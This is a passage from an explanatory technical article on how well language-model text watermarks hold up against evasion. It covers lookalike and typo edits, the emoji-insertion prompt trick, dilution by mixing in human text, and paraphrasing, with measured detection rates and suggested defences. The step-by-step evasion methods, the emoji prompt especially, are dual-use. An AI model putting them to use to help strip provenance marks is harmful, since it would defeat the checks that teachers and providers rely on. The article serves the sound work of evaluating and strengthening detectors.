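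Typos and deletions are harder to reverse because they remove information. If someone types "form" for "from" or shortens "then" to "the", the result is another correct word, so a spelling corrector can find the mistake only from the rest of the sentence. It may also change names and technical terms that were right. The corrector doesn't have to be perfect, though, because with h = 1 a restored word regains its own score, and so does the next word if it is intact.

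### The claim that any fixed defence can be bypassed

Zhang and colleagues argue that for any fixed defence, some edit gets around it. They tested four defences: a spelling corrector, Unicode normalisation, deletion of suspicious characters, and optical character recognition applied to an image of the text. The attacker knew which defence was in use and had a model of the detector, trained on earlier queries. It could combine several edits in one word but change at most 10% of the tokens.

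With the defences in place, this attacker evaded detection in 63% to 70% of cases, averaged over the five schemes. The ordinary version of the attack succeeded in 66% of cases against undefended detectors. DIP and Unbias raise these averages. For KGW alone, the attacker evaded detection in 30% of cases when the detector deleted suspicious characters, 43% when it corrected spelling, 45% when it normalised Unicode and 50% when it used optical character recognition.

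These results are weaker evidence against normalisation than they appear. For the Unicode defence, Zhang and colleagues used Python's standard library, whose normalisation forms don't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. The deletion defence removes a lookalike without restoring the right letter, so "letter" becomes "leter" and still splits into different tokens. Neither defence uses the kind of table that Creanga and Dinu found effective. The study also tested the defences one at a time, although a provider could strip invisible characters, convert lookalikes and then correct the spelling. It doesn't show how well the ordinary attack worked against a defended detector, so readers can't tell how much each defence helped.

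The claim is hard to dispute in principle, since an attacker who knows the repair can choose an edit it doesn't cover. But if a detector has a good lookalike table and also strips invisible characters, most of the edits left to the attacker are ones readers can see.

### Scoring characters instead of tokens

A watermark can also avoid the problem if its detector doesn't depend on tokens. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (Li, 2026) proposes a scheme that works on bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. The key and the preceding byte determine which half of the 256 values is green, and the model favours tokens whose bytes are mostly green. The detector removes spaces and invisible characters before counting green bytes, so inserting an invisible character has no effect. Changing one byte affects at most two byte scores,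 regardless of how the word splits into tokens.

Li compared this scheme with KGW and Unigram on texts of up to 200 tokens. The attack could edit 5% of the words and had full access to the detector's score, so it was much harsher than random editing. The figures are AUCs.

| Watermark | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Gemma 4 E4B, before | Gemma 4 E4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
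| KGW with Unicode normalisation | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Unigram | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Unigram with Unicode normalisation | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Byte-based scheme | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that marked texts usually scored lower than unmarked ones after the attack. Normalisation recovered little because the attacker could also use typos, deletions and swaps. The byte-based scheme was more robust, and its AUC after the attack rose to 0.60 on Qwen and 0.74 on Gemma with texts of up to 400 tokens. In a separate comparison, scoring whole characters worked about as well as scoring bytes, so the benefit seems to come from using small units.

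The scheme isn't ready for use. It was the weakest of the three before any attack, and it wrongly flagged up to 8.8% of human-written documents from a source not used in its calibration, against a target of 0.1%. Adding punctuation, digits or emoji at 30% of the gaps between words cut the AUC from 0.73 to almost zero. A version that counts only letters resisted this completely, but it would discard most of the content of a table of figures or a piece of code.

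### Whether the edited text is still usable

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 200 texts each for grammar, correctness and fluency on a scale from 0 to 3. The watermarked originals averaged 2.63, paraphrases 2.48, texts with character edits 2.24 and texts with word swaps 1.26. Readers minded the character edits much less than clumsy synonyms. But the researchers don't report the editing rate of the rated texts, so we can't conclude from these scores that readers would accept a text with half of its tokens altered.

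Perplexity doesn't reliably show how readable the edited text is either. On Llama texts, character edits raised perplexity by 54% on average at a rate of 0.1 but by only 47% at 0.5, even though the more heavily edited text is no easier to read. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and breaking up words adds fragments that may be easy to predict, which would lower the average.

Invisible characters and close lookalikes leave a page looking normal even when they affect half of the words, although a search for "letter" will miss any altered copy of that word. A detector can reverse these edits. Some of the substitutes that Zhang and colleagues give as examples are easier to see because they carry an accent, so a careful reader would notice them.

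For typos, deletions and swapped letters, a rate of 0.5 means an error in roughly every second word. A student couldn't hand in such an essay, and correcting the spelling would restore most of the original tokens. Even a rate of 0.1 puts about ten errors into a 100-token paragraph, and the detectors still caught most KGW, SynthID-Text and Unigram texts at that rate. Typos are more useful to someone posting automated comments, because readers expect a few mistakes in comments and the texts are often too short for a strong watermark.

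## Asking the model to insert emoji and deleting them afterwards

The emoji attack begins with the prompt, unlike word swaps and misspellings, which alter finished text. A user asks the model to put an emoji after every word of its answer, then deletes the emoji. This leaves ordinary prose with the model's words unchanged.

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, described the trick on Twitter in January 2023. Zhao and colleagues also call it the pineapple attack. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrated it in the KGW paper with a ChatGPT conversation dated 15 December 2022. The conversation showed that ChatGPT would follow the instruction but involved no detector, so at first only reasoning supported the claim that the trick defeats watermarks.

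### Why deleting the emoji erases the watermark

Suppose a model with a KGW watermark and h = 1 writes "The 🙂 ferry 🙂 leaves 🙂 at 🙂 noon". The user deletes the emoji and submits "The ferry leaves at noon". The detector then computes each green list from a different token than the model did:

| Word | Token that set the list during writing | Token that sets the list during detection |
|---|---|---|
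| ferry | 🙂 | The |
| leaves | 🙂 | ferry |
| at | 🙂 | leaves |
| noon | 🙂 | at |

The model favoured words on the emoji's green list, but whether a word is on that list is unrelated to its colour on the list that follows "The". Each word is therefore green with probability γ, as in unmarked text. The average z-score falls to about zero, however long the text is.

Words made of several tokens are a small exception. If the emoji come only between words, the later tokens of a long word keep their context at h = 1. These tokens add little to the score because the start of a word usually determines the rest, so the watermark has little influence on them.

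Hashing more of the preceding tokens doesn't help. With h = 4, the model chose "noon" using a hash of "leaves 🙂 at 🙂", but the detector hashes "The ferry leaves at". Sampling-based watermarks that hash recent tokens, such as Aaronson's, fail for the same reason, because the detector hashes the wrong tokens and computes different random numbers from the ones used to generate the text.

None of this contradicts the guarantee that Zhao and colleagues proved, which covers only a limited number of edits. Each deleted emoji counts as an edit, so the user makes about as many edits as there are words.

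### Watermarks that resist the attack

In their watermark benchmark *MarkMyWords*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) distinguish between schemes that derive their randomness from the preceding text and schemes that derive it from the key alone. They state that the emoji attack defeats every text-dependent scheme, but they did not include it in their tests.

A fixed-list watermark survives the deletion of the emoji because a word has the same colour whatever precedes it. Deletion causes more trouble for a scheme that takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence, one per position, because it shifts the remaining words. If one emoji is deleted before "ferry", the word moves from third token to second, and a detector that compares position by position would use the wrong number for it and for every later token. A detector that matches the text to the sequence by edit distance can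 skip the numbers used for the emoji, but this flexibility also makes chance matches more likely.

The claim about text-dependent schemes is too strong for the self-hash rule of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which a word's colour is determined by whichever of the h preceding tokens produces the smallest number. With h = 4 and an emoji that takes one token, the model's context holds the last two words and the emoji, while the detector's holds the last four words. Each of these five different tokens is equally likely to produce the smallest number. If one of the two shared words does, which happens 40% of the time, the colour is sure to survive. A watermark whose z-score falls to 40% of its former value is easy to miss in a short text, but about six times as much text would restore the score.

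### What the experiments found

In the SIR paper, Liu and colleagues tried the attack on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model from 2023. They asked the model to insert asterisks instead of emoji and removed them before detection. The F1 score in the table combines the share of watermarked texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A coin flip would score 50% on equal numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked texts.

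| Name in the SIR paper | What determines the favoured tokens | F1 before | F1 after | TPR after, at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW-1 | The key alone (h = 0) | 99.7% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| KGW-2 | The preceding token (h = 1) | 100% | 53.2% | 0.6% |
| KGW-4 | The three preceding tokens (h = 3) | 100% | 49.7% | 0.4% |
| SIR | The meaning of the preceding text | 100% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

KGW-1 is a fixed-list watermark, so its robustness is consistent with the theory. Its name suggests a context of one token, and one passage of the paper does define the number as the count of preceding tokens that enter the hash. But Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness to a "global red-green list", and when they test how easily an outsider can learn the rules of KGW-k, they count which words follow k − 1 fixed tokens. The ordinary KGW watermark with h = 1 is therefore their KGW-2, which fails as the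 theory predicts.

Some of the paper's other figures are harder to explain. At an FPR of 10%, it lists TPRs of 34.5% for KGW-2 and 38.9% for KGW-4, well above chance, and several of its F1 scores don't follow from the TPRs listed beside them. Such errors are far too small to explain the difference between 97% and less than 1%, but we can't tell from the experiment whether a faint signal remained.

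SIR survived because scattered asterisks hardly change a text's embedding. It did less well in a similar test in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024), where its detector detected 75.5% of the texts at an FPR of 1%. Unigram held up again, as did the paper's own new scheme, which had been trained on text with reordered tokens.

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks*, also used Llama-2-7B-chat and had it add two @ signs after each word of book reports, stories and fake news. They rank the attack among the most effective against KGW, together with typos, random token edits and translation. Their summary score for KGW, 0.53 out of 1, is a poor measure of the attack because half of the score reflects text quality and it averages the emoji attack with distillation. In distillation,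 an attacker trains a copy of the model, and this left more than 65% of KGW texts detectable. They also conclude that attacks on finished text are more practical because they don't require changing the model's weights, but only distillation requires that, since the emoji attack needs just an ordinary request.

### Emoji that stay in the text

Some studies use the name "emoji attack" for a different test. In the RMCW paper, Wang and colleagues inserted a random emoji after every word of finished texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then ran the detectors without removing the emoji. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught none of the KGW texts, 1.9% of the texts with a sampling-based watermark and 95.5% of the RMCW texts.

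The model chose these words without any emoji in the context, so a detector that strips emoji before scoring would recover the original tokens and, for KGW, the original TPR of 99.7%. The TPR was zero because the detector lacked this cleaning step. The step doesn't help against the actual attack, because the user has already removed the emoji, and removing them changed the contexts.

RMCW did well because its detector also examines every second token, every third token and so on, so it can skip inserted ones. When Wang and colleagues restricted the detector to adjacent tokens, its TPR fell to 86.1%. Neither figure shows how RMCW would perform if the model had written the emoji and the user had deleted them.

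Emoji left in place can also mislead a fixed-list detector. For example, with γ = 0.5, a watermarked text might have 100 different words, 80 of them green, and the same emoji after each word. If the emoji is red, the text has 80 green tokens out of 200 and scores z = −2.8. If the emoji is green, a human-written text with 50 green words out of 100 and the same emoji after each word has 150 green tokens out of 200 and scores z = 7.1, so the detector wrongly flags it as watermarked.

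Zhao and colleagues offer a remedy called "Unique", which counts each distinct token once. The hundred emoji then count as a single token, so the watermarked text scores 5.9 when the emoji is red and the human text scores 0.1 when it is green. They also derive a threshold for this detector that depends on the number of distinct tokens. In their test on 6,200 unmarked texts, including essays by learners of English, the measured false positive rates agreed well with the intended ones. They argue that "Unique" withstands emoji but did not test this, and their argument assumes that the emoji are still in the text. Once the user has deleted them, Unigram's ordinary detector works just as well. "Unique" also discards evidence, especially in long texts, where a larger share of the tokens are repeats.

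### Other reversible instructions

Zhao and colleagues describe the alphabet attack as a stronger version, in which the model inserts a known series of different tokens between its words. These tokens break the contexts just as emoji do. If the series stays in the text, "Unique" can't collapse it, but the inserted tokens are green only by chance and merely dilute the watermark. In the example of 80 green words out of 100, the z-score falls from 6.0 to 4.2. Deleting the series restores the full score of a fixed-list watermark.

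Changing the words themselves is more dangerous for a fixed list. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the model replaces every letter i with a Cyrillic lookalike, and the user then changes the letters back. The model chose its tokens for the altered spelling, but the detector scores the normal spelling, which has different tokens. A table of lookalikes can't help because the submitted text contains only ordinary letters. Words without an i keep their tokens, so a fixed list loses only part of its signal.

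Zhao and colleagues consider an extreme version of this attack, in which a secret codebook replaces every token with another one. The model writes in code and the user decodes the answer. They accept that this would break every watermark, including theirs, but see no real risk, because coded text is so unlike a model's training data that the model would probably write it poorly. They published this judgement in 2023 without testing it, and models have since become much better at following elaborate rules.

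### What the attack costs the user

A 500-word essay takes roughly 650 tokens, and inserting 500 emoji adds at least 500 more, which nearly doubles the length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that the user pays for the extra tokens and that they leave less room in the model's context for useful text. Neither drawback is likely to deter anyone who wants an essay or an email.

The main concern is the quality of the text, because the model has to write coherently while inserting an emoji after every word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered such attacks the strongest they knew of, provided that the model could follow the rule without writing worse. In their example of letter swapping, ChatGPT performed clearly worse. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say that the attack removes context-based watermarks completely, but that its success depends on how well the model follows instructions.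 When it works, the user keeps the stronger model's prose and doesn't need a second model to paraphrase it. The attack can't be used on a finished text, so it only helps someone who can ask the model for a new one.

None of these experiments used a model released in 2025 or 2026. The tests in which a model wrote the symbols and the researchers removed them used small Llama models from 2023, and Wang and colleagues used a Llama model from 2024. Because the weakness is in the hash rather than the model, a newer model with the same kind of watermark should be no safer. It would probably follow the instruction more reliably and write better while doing so. Whether a current chatbot would agree to the request depends on its provider.

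### What a provider can do

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on examples of such requests so that it learns to refuse them, as developers already do for other harmful prompts. Piet and colleagues think advanced prompt filtering might help. Neither group tested its proposal. A filter can easily recognise a request for an emoji after every word, and an answer that alternates between words and symbols is even easier to spot. But people have honest reasons to ask for emoji, asterisks and odd formatting, and a user can describe a reversible rule in many ways. A filter strict enough to catch every version would also refuse many harmless requests.

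Changing the watermark avoids this guessing. If the system ignored emoji and punctuation when computing the hash, deleting them would leave every context intact. The alphabet attack would still work, because it inserts ordinary tokens.

With h = 1, a provider could also repair the detector. Every word that follows the same emoji comes from the same green list, so the detector can score the whole text against that list. A provider that doesn't know which symbol the user chose can try a hundred common ones. To keep the overall FPR at 3 in 100,000, it would have to raise the threshold from z = 4 to about 5. In the original KGW experiment, 97.8% of the texts exceeded that higher threshold before any attack. A user who varies the symbols would defeat this repair too.

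## Mixing watermarked text with human writing

A student who pastes two chatbot paragraphs into an essay leaves the watermark in those paragraphs almost intact. The pasted tokens keep their colours, except that the first h tokens of each passage may change, because the detector now computes their green lists partly from the student's own words. But the student's tokens are green only by chance, so they dilute the surplus of green tokens that the detector measures.

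### How dilution lowers the score

Suppose that a fraction f of a document's T tokens is watermarked, and that green tokens are a fraction ε commoner than chance in that part. The marked part contributes a surplus of fεγT green tokens and the human part contributes none on average. The standard deviation still depends on the whole length, so

z = fεγT / √(γ(1 − γ)T) = f × ε√(γT / (1 − γ))

This is f times the score of a fully watermarked document of the same length. Because the score grows with the square root of the length, the document has to be 1/f² times as long to reach the same score, which is 16 times as long if 25% of it is watermarked and 100 times if 10% is.

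Adding human text around a watermarked passage of fixed length does less damage to the score. The surplus of green tokens stays the same while the standard deviation grows, so the score is multiplied by √f, where f is the watermarked fraction of the text. In the original KGW experiment, 200-token texts scored 8.4 on average. Such a text would score 4.2 in an 800-token essay and 2.7 in a 2,000-token essay. Adding about 685 human tokens would bring the score down to the threshold of 4.

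Splitting the passage hardly changes this result. Dividing it into five pieces loses at most 4h more scores, or 16 out of 200 when h = 4.

### The copy-paste experiments

In their follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues inserted watermarked passages into human-written documents of several lengths. Each document contained either one or three of these passages, making up either 10% or 25% of the text in total. In the hardest of these settings, a 600-token document contains three watermarked passages of 20 tokens each.

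Two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. Its summary gives an AUC above 0.95 for 150 marked tokens in a document of 600 (25%), but its results section gives less than 0.85 for a 25% setting at the same length. The text doesn't give the detector or the number of passages for either figure.

Unedited texts in the study scored about 8 to 10 at 200 tokens, which corresponds to 14 to 17 at 600. With 25% of the tokens marked, the dilution formula gives an average whole-document score of 3.5 to 4.3, and the bell curve then gives an AUC of at least 0.99. With 10% marked, the average is 1.4 to 1.7 and the AUC 0.84 to 0.89. Real texts vary more than the formula assumes, which lowers both AUCs. The lower result therefore looks more like one for a 10% setting, although a different detector could also explain it. Even with the higher AUC, a university that requires z = 4 would miss roughly half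 of the documents.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, repeated the test with other watermarks on text from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Watermark | Undiluted | 10% marked, one passage | 25% marked, one passage | 30% marked, three passages | 75% marked, three passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99% | 0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
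| Unigram | 99% | 86% | 71% | 71% | 99% |
| Aaronson's scheme | over 99% | 86% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| SIR | 98% | 34% | 36% | 36% | 46% |

Aaronson's scheme held up best overall, which Liang and colleagues attribute to stronger evidence in each token. The smaller differences are not very reliable. Unigram became harder to detect when the marked share rose from 10% to 25%, which dilution can't explain, and many of the figures are close to simple fractions such as 2/3, 5/6 and 5/7, which suggests that they are based on few texts. SIR did much better in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*, where, also at a false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught 71.5% of documents that combined 150 marked tokens with 600 human ones, and 91.2% with 200 marked tokens.

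A watermark that carries a message loses the message before it becomes undetectable. *MirrorMark* (2026) reports tests on 400-token texts with 36 hidden bits, where the attack replaced up to half of each text with other text. With half replaced, the detector for a version based on Aaronson's sampling rule still caught every text at a false positive rate of 1%, but it recovered only 90% of the bits, getting about four of the 36 wrong. The detector for MPAC, a green-list scheme, caught 61% of the texts and got about seven bits wrong.

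### Searching for the marked passage

A detector can avoid dilution by scoring the pasted passage alone, but it doesn't know where the passage is. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a search called WinMax:

1. The detector works out whether each token in the document is green.
2. It takes a window of L consecutive tokens and computes the usual z-score from the green tokens inside it.
3. It slides the window through the whole document and repeats this for every length L.
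4. It keeps the highest score that any window produced.
5. It compares this score with a threshold set by running the same search on unmarked text.

The last step is necessary because a search through many windows will find some high scores by luck. With γ = 0.25, six green tokens in a row score z = 4.2. A given run of six tokens is all green only once in 4,096 times, but about one human-written text in six contains such a run in its first 1,000 tokens. A detector that kept the ordinary threshold of 4 would wrongly flag these texts.

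A document of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 windows. The simplest way to keep the overall false positive rate at 1% is to divide 1% by the number of windows, which raises the detection threshold from z = 2.3 to about 5.5. This figure is rough because the windows overlap and the normal approximation is poor for short ones.

The whole-document test multiplies a single watermarked passage's score by √f, where f is the passage's share of the document. WinMax searches for the passage and can score it undiluted, but against a threshold of 5.5 instead of 2.3. The two methods break even when √f = 2.3 / 5.5, or when the passage makes up roughly 18% of the document. WinMax should do better below that share and the whole-document test above it. Splitting the passage favours the whole-document test. If a passage that scores 8.4 is split into three equal pieces, each scores only about 4.9, which is too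 low to pass the WinMax threshold on its own.

Some evaluations make watermarked passages easier to find than they would be in practice. In *Token-Specific Watermarking with Enhanced Detectability and Semantic Coherence for Large Language Models* (2024), the detector used a window of 200 tokens when the watermarked text stayed in one piece and 60 when the attack split it into three, but a teacher checking an essay would not know which window size to choose.

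### Faster searches and long documents

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, found that WinMax took about an hour per document when it tried every window length. They proposed a faster method, which divides the document into blocks of 32 tokens, then again into blocks of 64, 128 and so on, and tests each block. Any marked passage that is long enough contains a complete block at least a quarter of its length. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the length, that block should have about half the passage's z-score.

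They tested this on documents in which 10% of the text was watermarked. The results below are for news text and Llama-7B, at the settings where the document-level false positive rates were most similar.

| Watermark | FPR per document | Whole-document test | Block search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 3.4% | 60% | 91% |
| Unigram | 3.0% | 6% | 96% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 2.6% | 65% | 100% |

The whole-document test failed almost completely for Unigram, probably because a fixed list always gives a common word such as "the" the same colour, so the green share of human writing varies between documents. In 3,000 tokens with γ = 0.5, a human green share of 47% instead of 50% lowers the score by 3.3, enough to cancel the contribution of a short marked passage.

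For Unigram text from Mistral-7B, the block search's detection rate also held steady when the documents grew from 3,000 to 18,000 tokens but contained the same 300 watermarked tokens. At the strictest setting, it detected 72% to 73% of the documents at every length. However, the threshold for each block stayed the same while the number of blocks grew sixfold, so the risk of a false alarm per document could grow almost sixfold. A provider that wanted a constant false positive rate would have to raise the threshold for longer documents and would detect fewer of the watermarked ones.

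Zhao, Liao and colleagues find where a passage begins and ends by smoothing the scores of neighbouring tokens and marking the stretches that stay high. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the true and predicted passages divided by the total text the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the watermark, model and type of document. In the speed comparison, it took 2.2 seconds and scored 0.72, while the full WinMax search scored 0.98.

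Other researchers treat the boundaries as change points, places where the statistics of a sequence shift. The method in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2024) looks for one boundary, splits the text there and searches each part for more. In *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025), Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar instead look for stretches where the scores rise and later return to normal. They also prove limits on the error when a text contains several such stretches.

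In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) also tested a search for watermarked regions in long documents by placing 400 watermarked tokens inside Wikipedia text. Their watermark builds on Aaronson's scheme, and the detector gives more weight to tokens where a helper model predicts more plausible alternatives. The whole-document test failed to reach a significance level of 1% once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. A combined detector, which also searched for one or several marked regions, still reached a level below 0.01% at 12,000 tokens, where only 3.3% of the text was watermarked.

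The search worked less well when the marked text was scattered. In documents of 8,000 tokens, it found the watermark when the 400 marked tokens were split into up to three pieces, but detection weakened at five pieces of about 80 tokens each. Each extra piece gives the detector more combinations to consider, so it needs stronger evidence to report a watermark. Sander and colleagues also chose generation settings that strengthened the watermark, so detection in ordinary chatbot text might require longer passages.

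### Stored outputs and detectors without a watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared watermarking under copy-paste with two alternatives, retrieval and DetectGPT. In retrieval, the provider searches its archive for a stored output that resembles the submitted document. DetectGPT needs neither a watermark nor training on examples. It checks whether a language model assigns the text a higher probability than slightly reworded versions of it. Both alternatives weakened as the share of human text grew.

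When three-quarters of a document is human writing, its overall similarity to any stored output falls. DetectGPT has the same difficulty when it scores the document as a whole. The watermark detector has an advantage here because human tokens are green at a known rate of about γ, so it can calculate how much noise they add.

This weakness comes from comparing whole documents. Plagiarism checkers already match texts passage by passage, and a provider could search its archive the same way. A paragraph pasted in unchanged would then be easy to find, even if it were too short for a watermark detector.

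### Human edits scattered through the text

People often mix their own writing with a model's by replacing scattered words and phrases. These edits break up many contexts, so replacing 5% of the tokens at random disturbs about 26% of the scores at h = 5.

*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) measured how edits affect detection of Aaronson's scheme, using 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector caught 87.8% of the unedited texts. It caught 64.7% after random synonym swaps in 5% of the tokens, and 30.2% when the edits targeted the 5% with the strongest evidence of the watermark. The targeted attack is a worst case because it requires the key. The watermark was also weak before any edits, because the low sampling temperature of 0.3 left the model little choice of tokens.

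They argue that the usual detector wastes information by adding up all the scores, because noise from edited tokens can hide the few strong scores that remain. Their alternative, Tr-GoF, converts each token's score into a p-value, the chance that an unmarked token would score at least as high. For every p-value cut-off, it compares the share of tokens below the cut-off with the share expected in unmarked text. It then uses the largest difference, leaving out the most extreme values because they are unstable. A small group of intact tokens can stand out in this comparison even when the total score looks ordinary.

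The theory behind the test applies to very long texts of n tokens, in which a share n^(−p) of the tokens still carries the watermark and the model's most likely token has a probability of 1 − n^(−q) at each position. Li, Ruan and colleagues prove that detection is possible when q + 2p < 1, and that Tr-GoF achieves it throughout this range. Tests that add up scores succeed only when q + p < 1/2. As a rough illustration, if a text has 10,000 tokens and q = 0.4, the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5% at each position. Tests that add up scores then need around 40% of the tokens to still carry the watermark, while Tr-GoF needs around 6%. These boundaries ignore constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how many edits would prevent detection in a real text.

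The gain was smaller in practice. At a temperature of 0.1, the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30% of unedited 400-token texts, while the adding tests missed about 60%. At a temperature of 0.7, Tr-GoF was no better than Aaronson's own sum. When OPT-1.3B reproduced poems, Tr-GoF could still detect the watermark with an average of 39.5% of the tokens randomly replaced, compared with 38.0% for Aaronson's sum.

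### A human draft polished by a model

Copy-paste experiments don't cover one of the most common kinds of mixed text, a draft that a person wrote and then asked a chatbot to correct. The watermarked model generates every token of the corrected version, including the sentences it copies unchanged, so the watermark's contexts stay intact whatever their width. But a watermark has little effect on the copied sentences, because each token is almost fully determined by the draft and the text therefore has low entropy.

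Suppose the model gives each copied token a probability of 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly between green and red tokens. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the green share rises only from 50% to about 51.8%. The average text would need about 13,000 tokens, or 10,000 words, to reach z = 4, so a detector should usually classify a proofread essay as unmarked.

Heavier polishing leaves more evidence. If the model chooses freely at one token in five and copies the rest, the dilution formula applies with f = 0.2. A text that would otherwise score 8.4 at 200 tokens scores 1.7, and it needs about 1,100 tokens to reach the threshold. If the writer instead copies individual suggestions back into the original draft, some tokens also lose their original contexts. At h = 4, a five-token suggestion keeps only one of its scores.

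In the poem test by Li, Ruan and colleagues, the watermark mostly withstood slightly more edits in recited poems than in new ones. This result may not contradict the point above, because the model tested, OPT-1.3B, is small and has probably memorized few poems, so much of its recitation may have been new writing. A current chatbot can copy a draft it has been given far more reliably.

A teacher may care more about how much of an essay came from a model than about whether any of it did. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) studies how to estimate this share. The green count alone isn't enough to determine it. With γ = 0.25, a document that is 35% green could be one-fifth pasted text with a strong watermark (75% green) or half pasted text with a weak one (45% green). A model could also have written all of it while closely following a human draft. Separating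 these cases requires information about how much choice the model had at each token, which a detector without the original prompt and draft can only estimate.

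## The 2023 Maryland test of human and machine paraphrasing

The claim that watermarks in long texts survive paraphrasing comes from the follow-up study that Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland released in June 2023 and presented the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They had two language models and fourteen people rewrite watermarked text, then measured how much of the rewritten text a detector needed to recognise the watermark.

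### Rewriting by GPT-3.5 and DIPPER

The watermarked texts came from LLaMA-7B, a small open model, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For the machine experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used KGW with h = 1, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The paraphrasers were DIPPER and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

Before rewriting, the AUC was above 0.999. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 at about 200 tokens, but it was back above 0.9 by 600 tokens. This roughly matches the square-root rule. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.85 to 0.95 corresponds to an average z-score of 1.5 to 2.3. Tripling the length multiplies these averages by √3, which gives 2.5 to 4.0 and an AUC of at least 0.96.

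An AUC that high doesn't mean that the detector would catch most 600-token paraphrases in practice. The same bell curve gives these estimates for the weakest and strongest remaining watermarks:

| Average z at 600 tokens | AUC | Detected at an FPR of 1% | Detected at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 58% | 4% |
| 4.0 | 0.998 | 96% | 41% |

For this reason, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), who introduced DIPPER in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, recommend reporting detection at a fixed low false positive rate. Their measurements agree fairly well with the Maryland ones. According to the bell curve, a detector with a 1% false positive rate should catch between 30% and 70% of paraphrased texts at 300 tokens. Krishna and colleagues found that the KGW detector caught between 51% and 71% of texts paraphrased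 by DIPPER at its two strongest settings.

The results for long texts are less certain because few paraphrases reached 600 tokens. The paraphrases were shorter than the originals, sometimes by more than half. The longest ones may also contain more of the watermark than typical paraphrases, if paraphrasers copy more phrases when they shorten a text less.

### How reused phrases carry the watermark

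Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute the recovery to the names, technical terms and whole phrases that people and models reuse when they rewrite a text. For simplicity, each word in the following invented example is one token and punctuation doesn't count.

- Original: "The city council closed the old harbour in 1962 because it could not afford to repair the sea wall."
- Paraphrase: "Unable to pay for repairs to the sea wall, local officials shut the old harbour in 1962."

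The paraphrase reverses the order of the sentence but keeps "the sea wall" and "the old harbour in 1962". With h = 1, a word keeps its score if the word before it is also the same. This is true of six of the 17 words ("sea", "wall", "old", "harbour", "in" and "1962"). Both uses of "the" follow new words, so the detector checks them against new lists.

If 75% of the original was green, those six words contribute 4.5 green words on average and the other eleven contribute 2.75. The total is 7.25, compared with 4.25 in unmarked text. One such sentence is far too little evidence of a watermark, but a text made of them would be 43% green and would reach z = 4 after about 100 tokens.

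With a wider context of h = 4, only "1962" still has the same four words before it. A text made of such sentences would be 28% green and would need about 3,500 tokens. The Maryland result is therefore weak evidence about watermarks that hash four tokens, such as SynthID-Text. Anthropic's watermark for its Claude models is based on SynthID-Text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, this watermark survives light editing but a complete rewrite removes it.

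The example also favours the watermark by assuming that the reused words were as green as the rest. Names, dates and set phrases are the hardest for rewriters to change, and the model often had few likely alternatives for those words either. After "sea" in a sentence about harbour repairs, "wall" may have been likely whatever its colour. Such phrases are the most likely to survive but carry the least watermark, so the signal must come mainly from phrases that the rewriter could have changed but didn't.

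Because reused phrases stay together, the green tokens that survive should cluster too. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) built a detector on this idea in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*. It examines the green tokens window by window, then paraphrases the submitted text again and measures how much the pattern changes. They tested it on KGW texts with a weak bias (δ = 1.5) after up to eight rounds of paraphrasing by models with about 7 billion parameters. At 1,500 tokens, the AUC was still 0.91 after the eighth round. Some of the watermark evidently survives repeated paraphrasing, but an AUC of 0.91 is too low for a university to rely on when accusing a student.

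Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report the opposite result. They paraphrased KGW texts that the detector had initially caught, and the watermark became undetectable in all 100 valid attempts. But these attempts used only nine texts, because the detector had missed the other 21 of 30 before any paraphrasing. The watermark was therefore weak to begin with. The nine texts probably passed the detection threshold narrowly, so even a modest rewrite would push them below it. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can remove weak watermarks, but it doesn't test strong ones in long texts.

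### Fourteen human writers

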